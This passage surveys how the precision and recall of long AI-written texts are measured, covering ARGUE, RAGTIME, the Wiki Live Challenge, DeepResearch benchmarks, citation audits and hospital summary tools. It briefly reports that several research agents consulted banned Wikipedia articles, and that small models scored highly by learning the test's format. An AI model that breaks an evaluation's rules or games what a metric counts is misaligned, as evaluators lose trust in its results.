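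The reversal did not occur in English, where grok-4.3 ranked first by F1 and second by precision. It made 8.9 claims per explanation in English and only 4.3 in Portuguese, so its coverage depended on how much it wrote in each language. The English comparison is uneven because the hosting platform's content filter blocked 71 of the English prompts for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Santillana excluded those prompts from the two models' scores.

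Santillana repeated the test with US weather forecasts, using 150 records per language and five of the models. Each record gives the temperature, wind, chance of rain and state of the sky. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1 (0.857) although it was the least precise model. The most precise, grok-4.3, had an F1 of 0.661. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 again had the highest precision (0.975) but came third of five by F1.

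### Does asking for completeness help?

The models might have left facts out simply because nobody asked for them. To test this, Santillana gave five of the models an English prompt that told them to state every fact the data supported. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47:

| Model | Recall, neutral prompt | Recall, "state everything" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
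| gpt-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Santillana concludes that poor prompting does not explain the low coverage, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The two models with the lowest recall improved, and most of the fall in the mean comes from grok-4.3. Without that model, the mean falls from 0.545 to 0.52.

A drop from 0.84 to 0.27 after an instruction to say more is strange. Santillana describes a software fault that can cause such drops. When the claim extractor hit a usage limit, the program silently recorded zero coverage. The fault once reversed a ranking, which Santillana corrected by rescoring the answers. The paper doesn't link the fault to this experiment, but someone should repeat the experiment before relying on its result.

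### How far to trust the Formula 1 scores

Santillana also compared the automatic score with verdicts from a separate judge, gpt-5.5, on 120 explanations. The correlation was moderate, at 0.55 (Pearson) or 0.54 (Spearman). No people judged the explanations, and gpt-5.5 was also one of the models under test. Agreement was higher between scores that used a DeepSeek model to extract the claims and scores that used an OpenAI model. Both sets of scores ranked the systems identically, and the scores for individual explanations correlated at 0.82.

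Knowing the full list of facts helps in measuring recall but does not guarantee an accurate precision score. The extractor looks only for the kinds of claim on its list, such as pit laps and finishing positions. In one case, the data mentioned a protected teammate without naming him. A model named him as Verstappen and added that the move had affected the championship. Neither claim was in the data, but the extractor ignored both, so the explanation got perfect precision.

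Systems can also learn which facts an evaluation counts. Santillana trained several small models on explanations that a program had written from templates, and they reached an F1 of about 0.98. Even one with a billion parameters outscored every model in the table. The templates state exactly the facts that the evaluation counts, so the result shows that the small models learned the format. Santillana acknowledges that it doesn't show how they would do on other kinds of explanations.

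### Scoring sentence by sentence with ARGUE

Mayfield and colleagues' ARGUE framework scores a report that cites sources by asking up to eight yes/no questions about each sentence. The answers determine whether the sentence counts as a success, counts as a failure or doesn't affect the score.

The assessor counts a sentence with a citation as a failure if the cited document doesn't support it. If the document does support it, the sentence is a success if it answers one of the nugget questions and has no effect otherwise. A sentence without a citation is a failure only if it needs one and its claim is appearing for the first time.

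Suppose a page about the bridge contains these sentences:

| Sentence | Cites the inspection report? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The weight limit is now 18 tonnes. | yes | reward |
| The bridge opened in 1962. | yes | ignore, because no nugget asks for it |
| About 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day. | yes | penalize, because the report has no such figure |
| Repairs will cost about £400,000. | no | penalize, because it needs a citation |
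| The council will have to find that £400,000. | no | ignore, because it repeats an earlier claim |
| This page describes the state of the bridge. | no | ignore, because it needs no citation |

One of the three sentences earns credit, so precision is 1/3. Recall is scored separately, and a nugget counts towards it only if the page states the nugget with a valid citation.

ARGUE has a rule for sentences that report missing information, such as "The inspection report gives no traffic count." If the official asked for traffic figures, the assessor can add a nugget whose answer is that the documents don't give any, and the sentence then earns credit. Without such a nugget, the sentence counts as a failure, even though it is true and the official might find it useful.

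Mayfield and colleagues don't penalize correctly cited sentences that match no nugget, because another assessor might have listed that information as a nugget. They insist that people create the nuggets, even when software does the matching, to avoid the kind of circularity that inflated the scores of the Llama-based runs at RAGTIME.

### Long sentences and claim-level scoring

ARGUE's main weakness is that it judges whole sentences. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) object in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* that this penalises a sentence too harshly when one of its several claims is unsupported, and so favours unnaturally short sentences.

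Page A shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each of its four sentences cites the inspection report. The first is correct and covers one nugget. The long second sentence fails because the inspection date is wrong, so the page gets no credit for the four required facts in it. The sentence about 1962 doesn't change either score, and the one about traffic fails. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/10 and F1 is 0.15. If the writer put each claim in its own sentence, precision would be 5/7, recall 5/10 and F1 0.59, even though the information and errors would be the same.

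Martin and colleagues propose InfoF1, the F1 score of precision and recall when both are counted in claims. In their tests on three datasets, including RAGTIME, their framework agreed with human judgments more closely than ARGUE did. They were testing their own framework, but the page A calculation supports their objection.

### Results from NeuCLIR and RAGTIME

TREC first used ARGUE in 2024, in a pilot task of its NeuCLIR track on searching across languages. Systems had to answer an English request with an English report based on Chinese, Persian or Russian news. Four teams submitted 17 runs per language, and NIST's assessors wrote about 14 nugget questions per request. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top runs came close to 0.9 on the main ARGUE score, the sentence-level precision described above, but the best nugget recall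 was below 0.5.

Their detailed tables show that only the Persian reports came close to 0.9. In each language, a GPT-4o system from Johns Hopkins University had the highest score on both measures:

| Source documents | ARGUE score | Nugget recall | F1 of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Persian | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The Persian reports were much more precise than the Chinese ones, but F1 is the same for both because low recall dominates it.

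The systems could not have avoided some of the missing recall. On average, 3.45 of the 13.8 nugget questions per request had no answer in the Persian documents. If those questions stayed in the denominator, a perfect report could have reached a recall of only 0.75. The nugget lists also missed an average of 1.9 supported facts per Persian report that assessors considered crucial.

At RAGTIME in 2025, no run led on both nugget coverage and sentence support. The run with the highest coverage, 0.23, had a support of 0.31, and the run with the highest support, 0.64, had a coverage of 0.18. Their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.116 and 0.127, although their reports had quite different faults.

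These scores are low partly because the rules were strict. A sentence counted as supported only if each document it cited supported all of it, so a sentence that combined facts from two sources failed. A nugget counted only if it was in a supported sentence. An error in assigning the work also left about a third of the support judgments undone, and GPT-5 Mini filled them in. Its verdicts were so strict that marking every missing case "unsupported" produced nearly the same system rankings.

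The automatic evaluation gave much higher scores than the human evaluation. The run with the best human F1 scored 0.562 instead of 0.145. The two evaluations agreed moderately on the order of the systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.62 for F1. Errors in both the support check and the nugget matching affect the combined score, so a difference of a few hundredths between two systems may not be meaningful.

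### The effect of length

RAGTIME also tested what happens when systems have more room. Each request came with a limit of 2,000 characters and again with a limit of 10,000. Here are some of the automatic scores:

| Run | Coverage, short | Support, short | F1, short | Coverage, long | Support, long | F1, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hltime-gpt5.searcher | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
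| genaius-question | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| cru-ablR- | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| IDACCS_nugget | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| WueRAG | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Coverage rose in every row, but by much less than the fivefold increase in the limit. WueRAG hardly changed because its reports stayed at about 1,200 characters. Lawrie and colleagues suggest in the RAGTIME overview that systems hallucinate more as reports get longer. The individual runs don't show this consistently, since support fell for IDACCS_nugget but rose for hltime-gpt5.searcher.

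Longer text can also lower F1 if the additions are poor. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the wordiest of the six models that Jafari and colleagues tested on LongFact, had the highest recall but ranked fourth by F1.

Like precision and recall, F1 ignores length, so a slightly fuller report can score higher even if it takes five times as long to read. Comparisons are fair only when all systems have the same length limit and the evaluator cuts off anything beyond it, as the RAGTIME organisers did.

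### When to report two numbers

A single score is useful for automated tasks such as ranking fifty systems, picking the best of several drafts or training a model. The evaluator should choose β before seeing the results, for the same reason as with error weights, and publish it with the score.

For most other purposes, a report should give precision and recall separately. An F1 of 0.60 could belong to page A or to a page with the same precision and recall swapped. Page A mainly needs more facts, while the other page mainly needs its errors removed. Separate scores also let readers apply their own β, since the council official and a journalist looking for one safe fact to quote could reasonably prefer different pages.

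A minimum precision is sometimes easier to justify than a value of β. The council could reject any page with a precision below 0.95 and rank the rest by recall. Extra coverage then couldn't make up for errors, whereas in an F-score it can. Page A would fail in its current form, but if an editor corrected the inspection date and deleted the traffic figure, its precision would be 1.00 and its recall 0.60. Page B would need four more facts to match that recall.

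*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that precision and recall both treat an answer as a list of separate facts, so they can't show whether the facts are in the right order or belong together. Putting more weight on recall doesn't fix this. To check whether a page explains why the weight limit fell, an evaluator has to make that explanation one of the required facts or read the page.

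## Results on encyclopedia articles, research reports and medical summaries

Few studies measure both precision and recall on the same long documents, though one does so for encyclopedia articles. Audits of AI research reports usually check either the citations or the coverage, and studies of medical summaries often count invented details without listing what a summary should contain.

### The Wiki Live Challenge

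*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared encyclopedia articles written by eleven deep research agents with Wikipedia's own articles on the same 100 subjects. A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and then writes a long report, usually with citations. The agents were told not to read the Wikipedia articles. All 100 Wikipedia articles are "Good Articles", which means they passed a review by Wikipedia editors. They date from March to December 2025, so most of the models are unlikely to have been trained on them.

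The required facts are all those that Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted from the Wikipedia article, weighted equally. The average number of facts per Wikipedia article ranges from 70 for food and farming to 224 for warfare. For each fact, a program finds the ten most relevant statements in the agent's article, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checks whether they confirm it.

The same model checks how many of the cited statements their cited pages support, which gives the reference accuracy. The table gives percentages for the nine systems with both scores:

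| System | Coverage of Wikipedia's facts | Reference accuracy | Conflicts with Wikipedia | Conflicts with cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8 | 41.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Perplexity | 29.2 | 28.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8 | 67.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 25.1 | 57.4 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| Doubao | 23.0 | 37.1 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 22.2 | 61.4 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 21.0 | 67.6 | 10.5 | 3.1 |
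| Grok | 20.7 | 60.6 | 11.4 | 5.0 |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 24.7 | 2.9 |

One system had the highest coverage, at 31%, and another had the highest reference accuracy, at 68%. The nine systems' rankings on the two measures were practically unrelated (Kendall's tau of −0.06). Gemini 3 Pro ranked near the top on both, while Perplexity ranked second on coverage and second to last on reference accuracy.

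Reference accuracy partly reflects how a system places its citations. Wang and colleagues think Perplexity scored low because it cited only some of the pages it used, and that LangChain with GPT-4.1 scored low because it cited so little. Some cited pages were also behind paywalls. Wang and colleagues therefore treat reference accuracy as a supplementary measure.

Only 3% to 7% of statements contradicted the page they cited. For LangChain with GPT-5, the cited page supported about 68% of statements, contradicted 3%, and did neither for the remaining 29% or so. Conflicts with Wikipedia were more common. LangChain with GPT-4.1 had the fewest conflicts with its cited pages but by far the most with Wikipedia, possibly because it relied on poor sources. Errors in Wikipedia could also explain some of these conflicts.

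Another weakness of the coverage scores is that several agents read Wikipedia despite a ban. The three systems with the highest coverage also cited the banned article most often, in 34% of Perplexity's statements, 23% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Wang and colleagues removed those statements before measuring coverage, but an agent that has read the article can search for the same facts elsewhere and cite other pages for them. Removing the statements could also have lowered the scores by discarding facts that the agents would have found without Wikipedia. Among the systems that largely complied with the ban, o3 had the highest coverage, at 25%.

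### Why low coverage of one article does not prove a page is poor

Coverage of 31% is less bad than it sounds, because the list contains every fact in one particular article. Wikipedia requires much less of a Good Article, which has to address "the main aspects of the topic" and avoid unnecessary detail. An agent's article could do both and still miss most of the list.

People who write about the same subject also choose different facts, as work on the Pyramid method showed for summaries. The most useful comparison would be a second human article on each subject, written independently and scored against the first. If the second article covered 40% of the facts in the first, an agent's 31% would be a respectable score. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison, so it is unclear how much higher than 31% an agent should be expected to score.

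Another part of their study suggests that an article can be judged broader than Wikipedia's while covering only a minority of the facts on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each agent's article with the Wikipedia article on 39 criteria, eight of them about breadth. Gemini 3 Pro won 67% of the comparisons on breadth, although it covered only 29% of Wikipedia's facts. The judge may have favoured a model from its own family, but LangChain with GPT-5 also won 60% while covering 21% of the facts. In a sample of 390 judgments across all the criteria, the judge agreed with people 84% of the time.

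Low coverage can still reveal a weakness. For an article on parasitic ants, all the agents gave general definitions, but none found the precise figures, such as gene counts. A biologist would miss these figures, though a general reader might not. Weighting the facts by importance, as Jafari and colleagues do, would show whether the agents are missing essential facts or only details.

### Citation checks on research reports

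DeepResearch Bench, from 2025, set the pattern for later tests of research agents. It has 100 tasks in 22 fields. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it compares each report with a reference report on qualities such as comprehensiveness and insight, and separately checks whether the cited pages support the claims. The comprehensiveness rating is not a recall score, because it doesn't count facts from a fixed list. Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DeepResearch Bench, add that AI agents wrote the reference reports and that their quality is not guaranteed.

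Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. OpenAI's agent reached 57% in the Wiki Live Challenge. The tasks and checkers were different, so the lower figure doesn't show that the agent got worse.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compared every statement in a report with every source that the report listed, whether or not the statement cited it. They asked 303 questions, 168 of them on debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. GPT-5 did most of the checking. On 100 checks of factual support, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with those of people. These are the results for five research agents in August 2025, in per cent:

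| Agent | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | One-sided answers on debated issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1 | 12.5 | 54.7 |
| YouChat | 72.3 | 74.6 | 63.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 90.2 | 94.8 |
| Perplexity | 58.0 | 97.5 | 63.1 |
| Gemini | 50.3 | 53.6 | 80.1 |

Gemini ranks last in citation accuracy but second in the share of statements with support. The last column is a crude measure of recall: how often an answer did not include at least one argument on each side.

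Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. An average Perplexity report had 30 statements and about six citations. If 58% of the citations were accurate, three or four supported their statements. But only about seven statements were relevant to the question, and if 97.5% of those had no support, the average report had about 0.2 supported relevant statements. Both percentages can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. DeepTRACE's definitions are useful, but someone should recalculate the scores before anyone uses them to choose a system.

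*Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 newer models on 130 questions. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The cited page supported the claim less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who only checks whether a linked page looks relevant will therefore miss most of the bad citations.

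The same study found that more searching made citations less accurate. When GPT-5.4 could make at most two tool calls, such as web searches, 79% of its citations passed. The pass rate fell to 46% with a limit of ten calls and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. The study did not measure coverage, so it doesn't show whether the extra searching found more of the facts a reader needs.

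The low scores may be partly due to the checker. The relevance test reads only the first 5,000 characters of a cited page. If the test of factual support has the same limit, it rejects any claim whose evidence comes later on the page.

In multi-agent systems, facts can also get separated from their sources as one agent passes notes to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found that in the two systems it examined with stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the agent that directs the others. Changes aimed at the weak points raised citation precision by 3 to 7 percentage points and citation recall by 5, without making the reports worse.

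### Coverage of research reports

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), the successor to DeepResearch Bench, measures recall instead of citation accuracy. It starts from 132 review articles and reports by experts. A language model turned each one into a research task with about 71 criteria, and experts spent more than 400 hours correcting them.

Each criterion specifies the answer a report must contain. For example, a report on why small cities lose workers must state that the available jobs don't match the workers' skills, and it gets no credit for just giving some reasons. The judgments of the checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched people's on 92% of the criteria in a sample of ten reports.

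The table compares the recall scores with the order in which the same eight systems finished for coverage in the Wiki Live Challenge:

| System | Recall in DeepResearch Bench II (%) | Rank for coverage in the Wiki Live Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 40.0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 1 |
| Doubao | 34.8 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 34.2 | 7 |
| Grok | 33.5 | 8 |
| Perplexity | 33.1 | 2 |
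| Tongyi | 23.0 | 6 |

The two rankings agree only weakly (Kendall's tau is 0.29), even though many of the same researchers built both tests and used Gemini models as checkers. Perplexity moves the most, from second to seventh. It also cited the forbidden Wikipedia articles most often, which may have helped it rank second. But five of the recall scores lie within two points of one another, so small differences in tasks could easily reorder them.

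Newer systems do better. The best total score, which also counts analysis and presentation, was 45% in the original test. The top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard is now 56.1% on 130 tasks.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) generates the list of required facts automatically. Its program starts from a Wikipedia article, follows links up to three steps away and arranges the subjects in a tree. Each link becomes a required fact about how two subjects are related. The 144 tasks have about 306 such facts each, and the agents see only a general research request.

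Huang and colleagues score breadth and depth separately. Breadth gives the ten main branches of a task equal weight, so an agent can't score well by exhausting one of them. Depth measures how far a report follows each chain of related facts, and a missing link reduces the credit for the facts beyond it. Overall coverage is

√(breadth × depth)

calculated for each task and then averaged. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall coverage, 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%. Grok was second of the 16 systems for breadth but fifth for depth.

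Claude's lead calls for some caution because an earlier Claude model chose the links and wrote both the requests and the criteria. Basing the list on Wikipedia may also have affected the scores. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a setup that let it search only a saved copy of Wikipedia. The setup also changed how the model worked, so the source may not account for the whole gain, but an agent does have an advantage if it consults the same source as the list's author.

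In *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, the score called "factual accuracy" is also close to a measure of recall. The score uses an average of 20.5 criteria per task, of which 20.1 describe facts the report should state, so most false additions don't lower the score.

Perplexity's own agent had the highest overall score, 70.5%. The company has an interest in that result, though some of its choices worked against its product. It drew the tasks from requests where users had seemed unhappy with Perplexity's answers, and it had experts revise any task on which its agent scored above 90%. The agent ranked first with each of three judges, but its score ranged from 50% to 76% depending on the judge.

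Perplexity's agents have finished first, second and second to last in three tests of coverage within a few months. The versions differ, but a buyer who saw only one of these tests would be misled. The buyer would do better to list the required facts for a few real tasks, then check the resulting reports for both those facts and the accuracy of their citations.

None of these citation checks tests whether the cited page is correct. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim and its citation to the passage and the reliability of the source.

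### A summary tool in hospital records

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues released a preprint on Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patient records in Epic Systems' electronic health record software. The study covered 706 summaries from a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results.

The researchers built an automatic checker that splits a summary into small claims. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in the remaining 671 summaries as hallucinations.

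The headline figure means that about one claim in eight was flagged, not that one summary in eight contains an invention. Summaries contain about 60 claims each, so an average of seven claims per summary were flagged.

The checker disagreed with the physicians on nine claims. If it makes mistakes at the same rate elsewhere, the true share of hallucinations could be from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether the mistakes are false alarms or misses. Even 9% would mean five hallucinations per summary. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because a test on five summaries can't represent every kind of patient. Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as "fabricated", but its figures don't separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones.

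On average, the tool used 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. This percentage doesn't measure recall, because notes in a patient's record repeat one another and one good discharge summary may contain most of what a doctor needs. But if the only mention of an allergy is in an unread note, the summary can't include it. To measure recall, clinicians would have to list the facts that a summary must include.

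Earlier tools were selective because they could process only a limited amount of text. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an Epic tool at UC San Diego that was limited to 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, including its own output, so it summarized only certain kinds of notes. Newer models can process far more text, so the low share in the 2026 study may have another cause.

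When the tool summarized a record again, the new summary had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A clinician who checks one summary therefore learns little about the next, and an evaluator should score several summaries for each patient.

### Grading errors and omissions by harm

Wrong claims differ in how much they could harm a patient, which an error rate does not measure. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians review 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, or about 190, and judged 44% of these serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

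Asgari and colleagues also report an omission rate of 3.45%. This is not directly comparable with the 1.47% rate, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the note and a fair omission rate needs a different denominator. The 1.47% rate is also not directly comparable with the Epic tool's, because Asgari and colleagues counted whole sentences in notes from test configurations, while the 2026 study counted smaller claims in summaries of hospital records.

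*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a way to rate errors and omissions on one scale. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They evaluated 356 of the 7,545 notes for hallucinations, omissions, details that should not have been included, and bias. They rated each problem from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if uncorrected. For example, an invented detail about a patient's holiday might get a 0 and a missing penicillin allergy a 5.

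Omissions were the most common problem in a ten-week pilot at Stanford, in which a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 11 physicians draft hospital summaries each night. epocrates, a medical information service, reports rates of 25% for missing information, 20% for factual mistakes and 2% for invented content. The study found a low potential for harm overall, according to TechTarget.

Many of the missing items were events that happened after the system wrote the draft, or laboratory results stored outside the notes, so the system could not have included them. In other cases, it had the information but failed to identify it as important. An evaluator who wants to improve the model should count only this last kind of omission, by measuring recall against the notes. A physician who has to sign the summary needs to know about every omission, which requires measuring recall against the patient's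 whole history.

The harm also depends on whether someone corrects the draft. In a pilot of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health, residents edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports a concern that polished text makes people less likely to notice mistakes. If so, a low editing rate is poor evidence that a summary is accurate.

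### What errors and omissions cost in each field

A missing detail usually does little damage in an encyclopedia, because readers can look elsewhere and an editor can add it later. But an invented fact can spread as people copy it. Wikipedia's criteria reflect the same priorities, requiring a citation for anything a reader could reasonably challenge but coverage of only the main aspects of a topic. Precision should therefore come first, together with recall of a short list of essential facts.

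Omissions matter more in a research report, because people often commission one to avoid reading the sources. An investor can check a suspicious profit figure by following its citation, but can't tell from the report that it leaves out a lawsuit. The newest benchmarks give more weight to coverage, while separate audits check citations, so someone who has to make a decision based on the report needs both kinds of evaluation.

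A medical summary can harm a patient by omitting a fact or by inventing one. Omitting a penicillin allergy could lead to a dangerous prescription, and inventing one could deny the patient the best antibiotic. *DRACO* deducts 50 to 500 points for harmful medical content, compared with typical penalties of 10 to 25 in other fields, and awards at most 20 for a required fact. One dangerous recommendation can lose as many points as omitting 25 of the most valuable facts.

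That balance makes sense for a research question about medicine, but it would penalize omissions too little in a hospital summary. The 2026 study of Epic's tool emphasizes the hallucination rate, although missing information was the larger problem at Stanford. Hospitals could start with a short list of items that every summary must get right, such as allergies, current medicines and pending test results, and have clinicians grade all other errors and omissions by harm.
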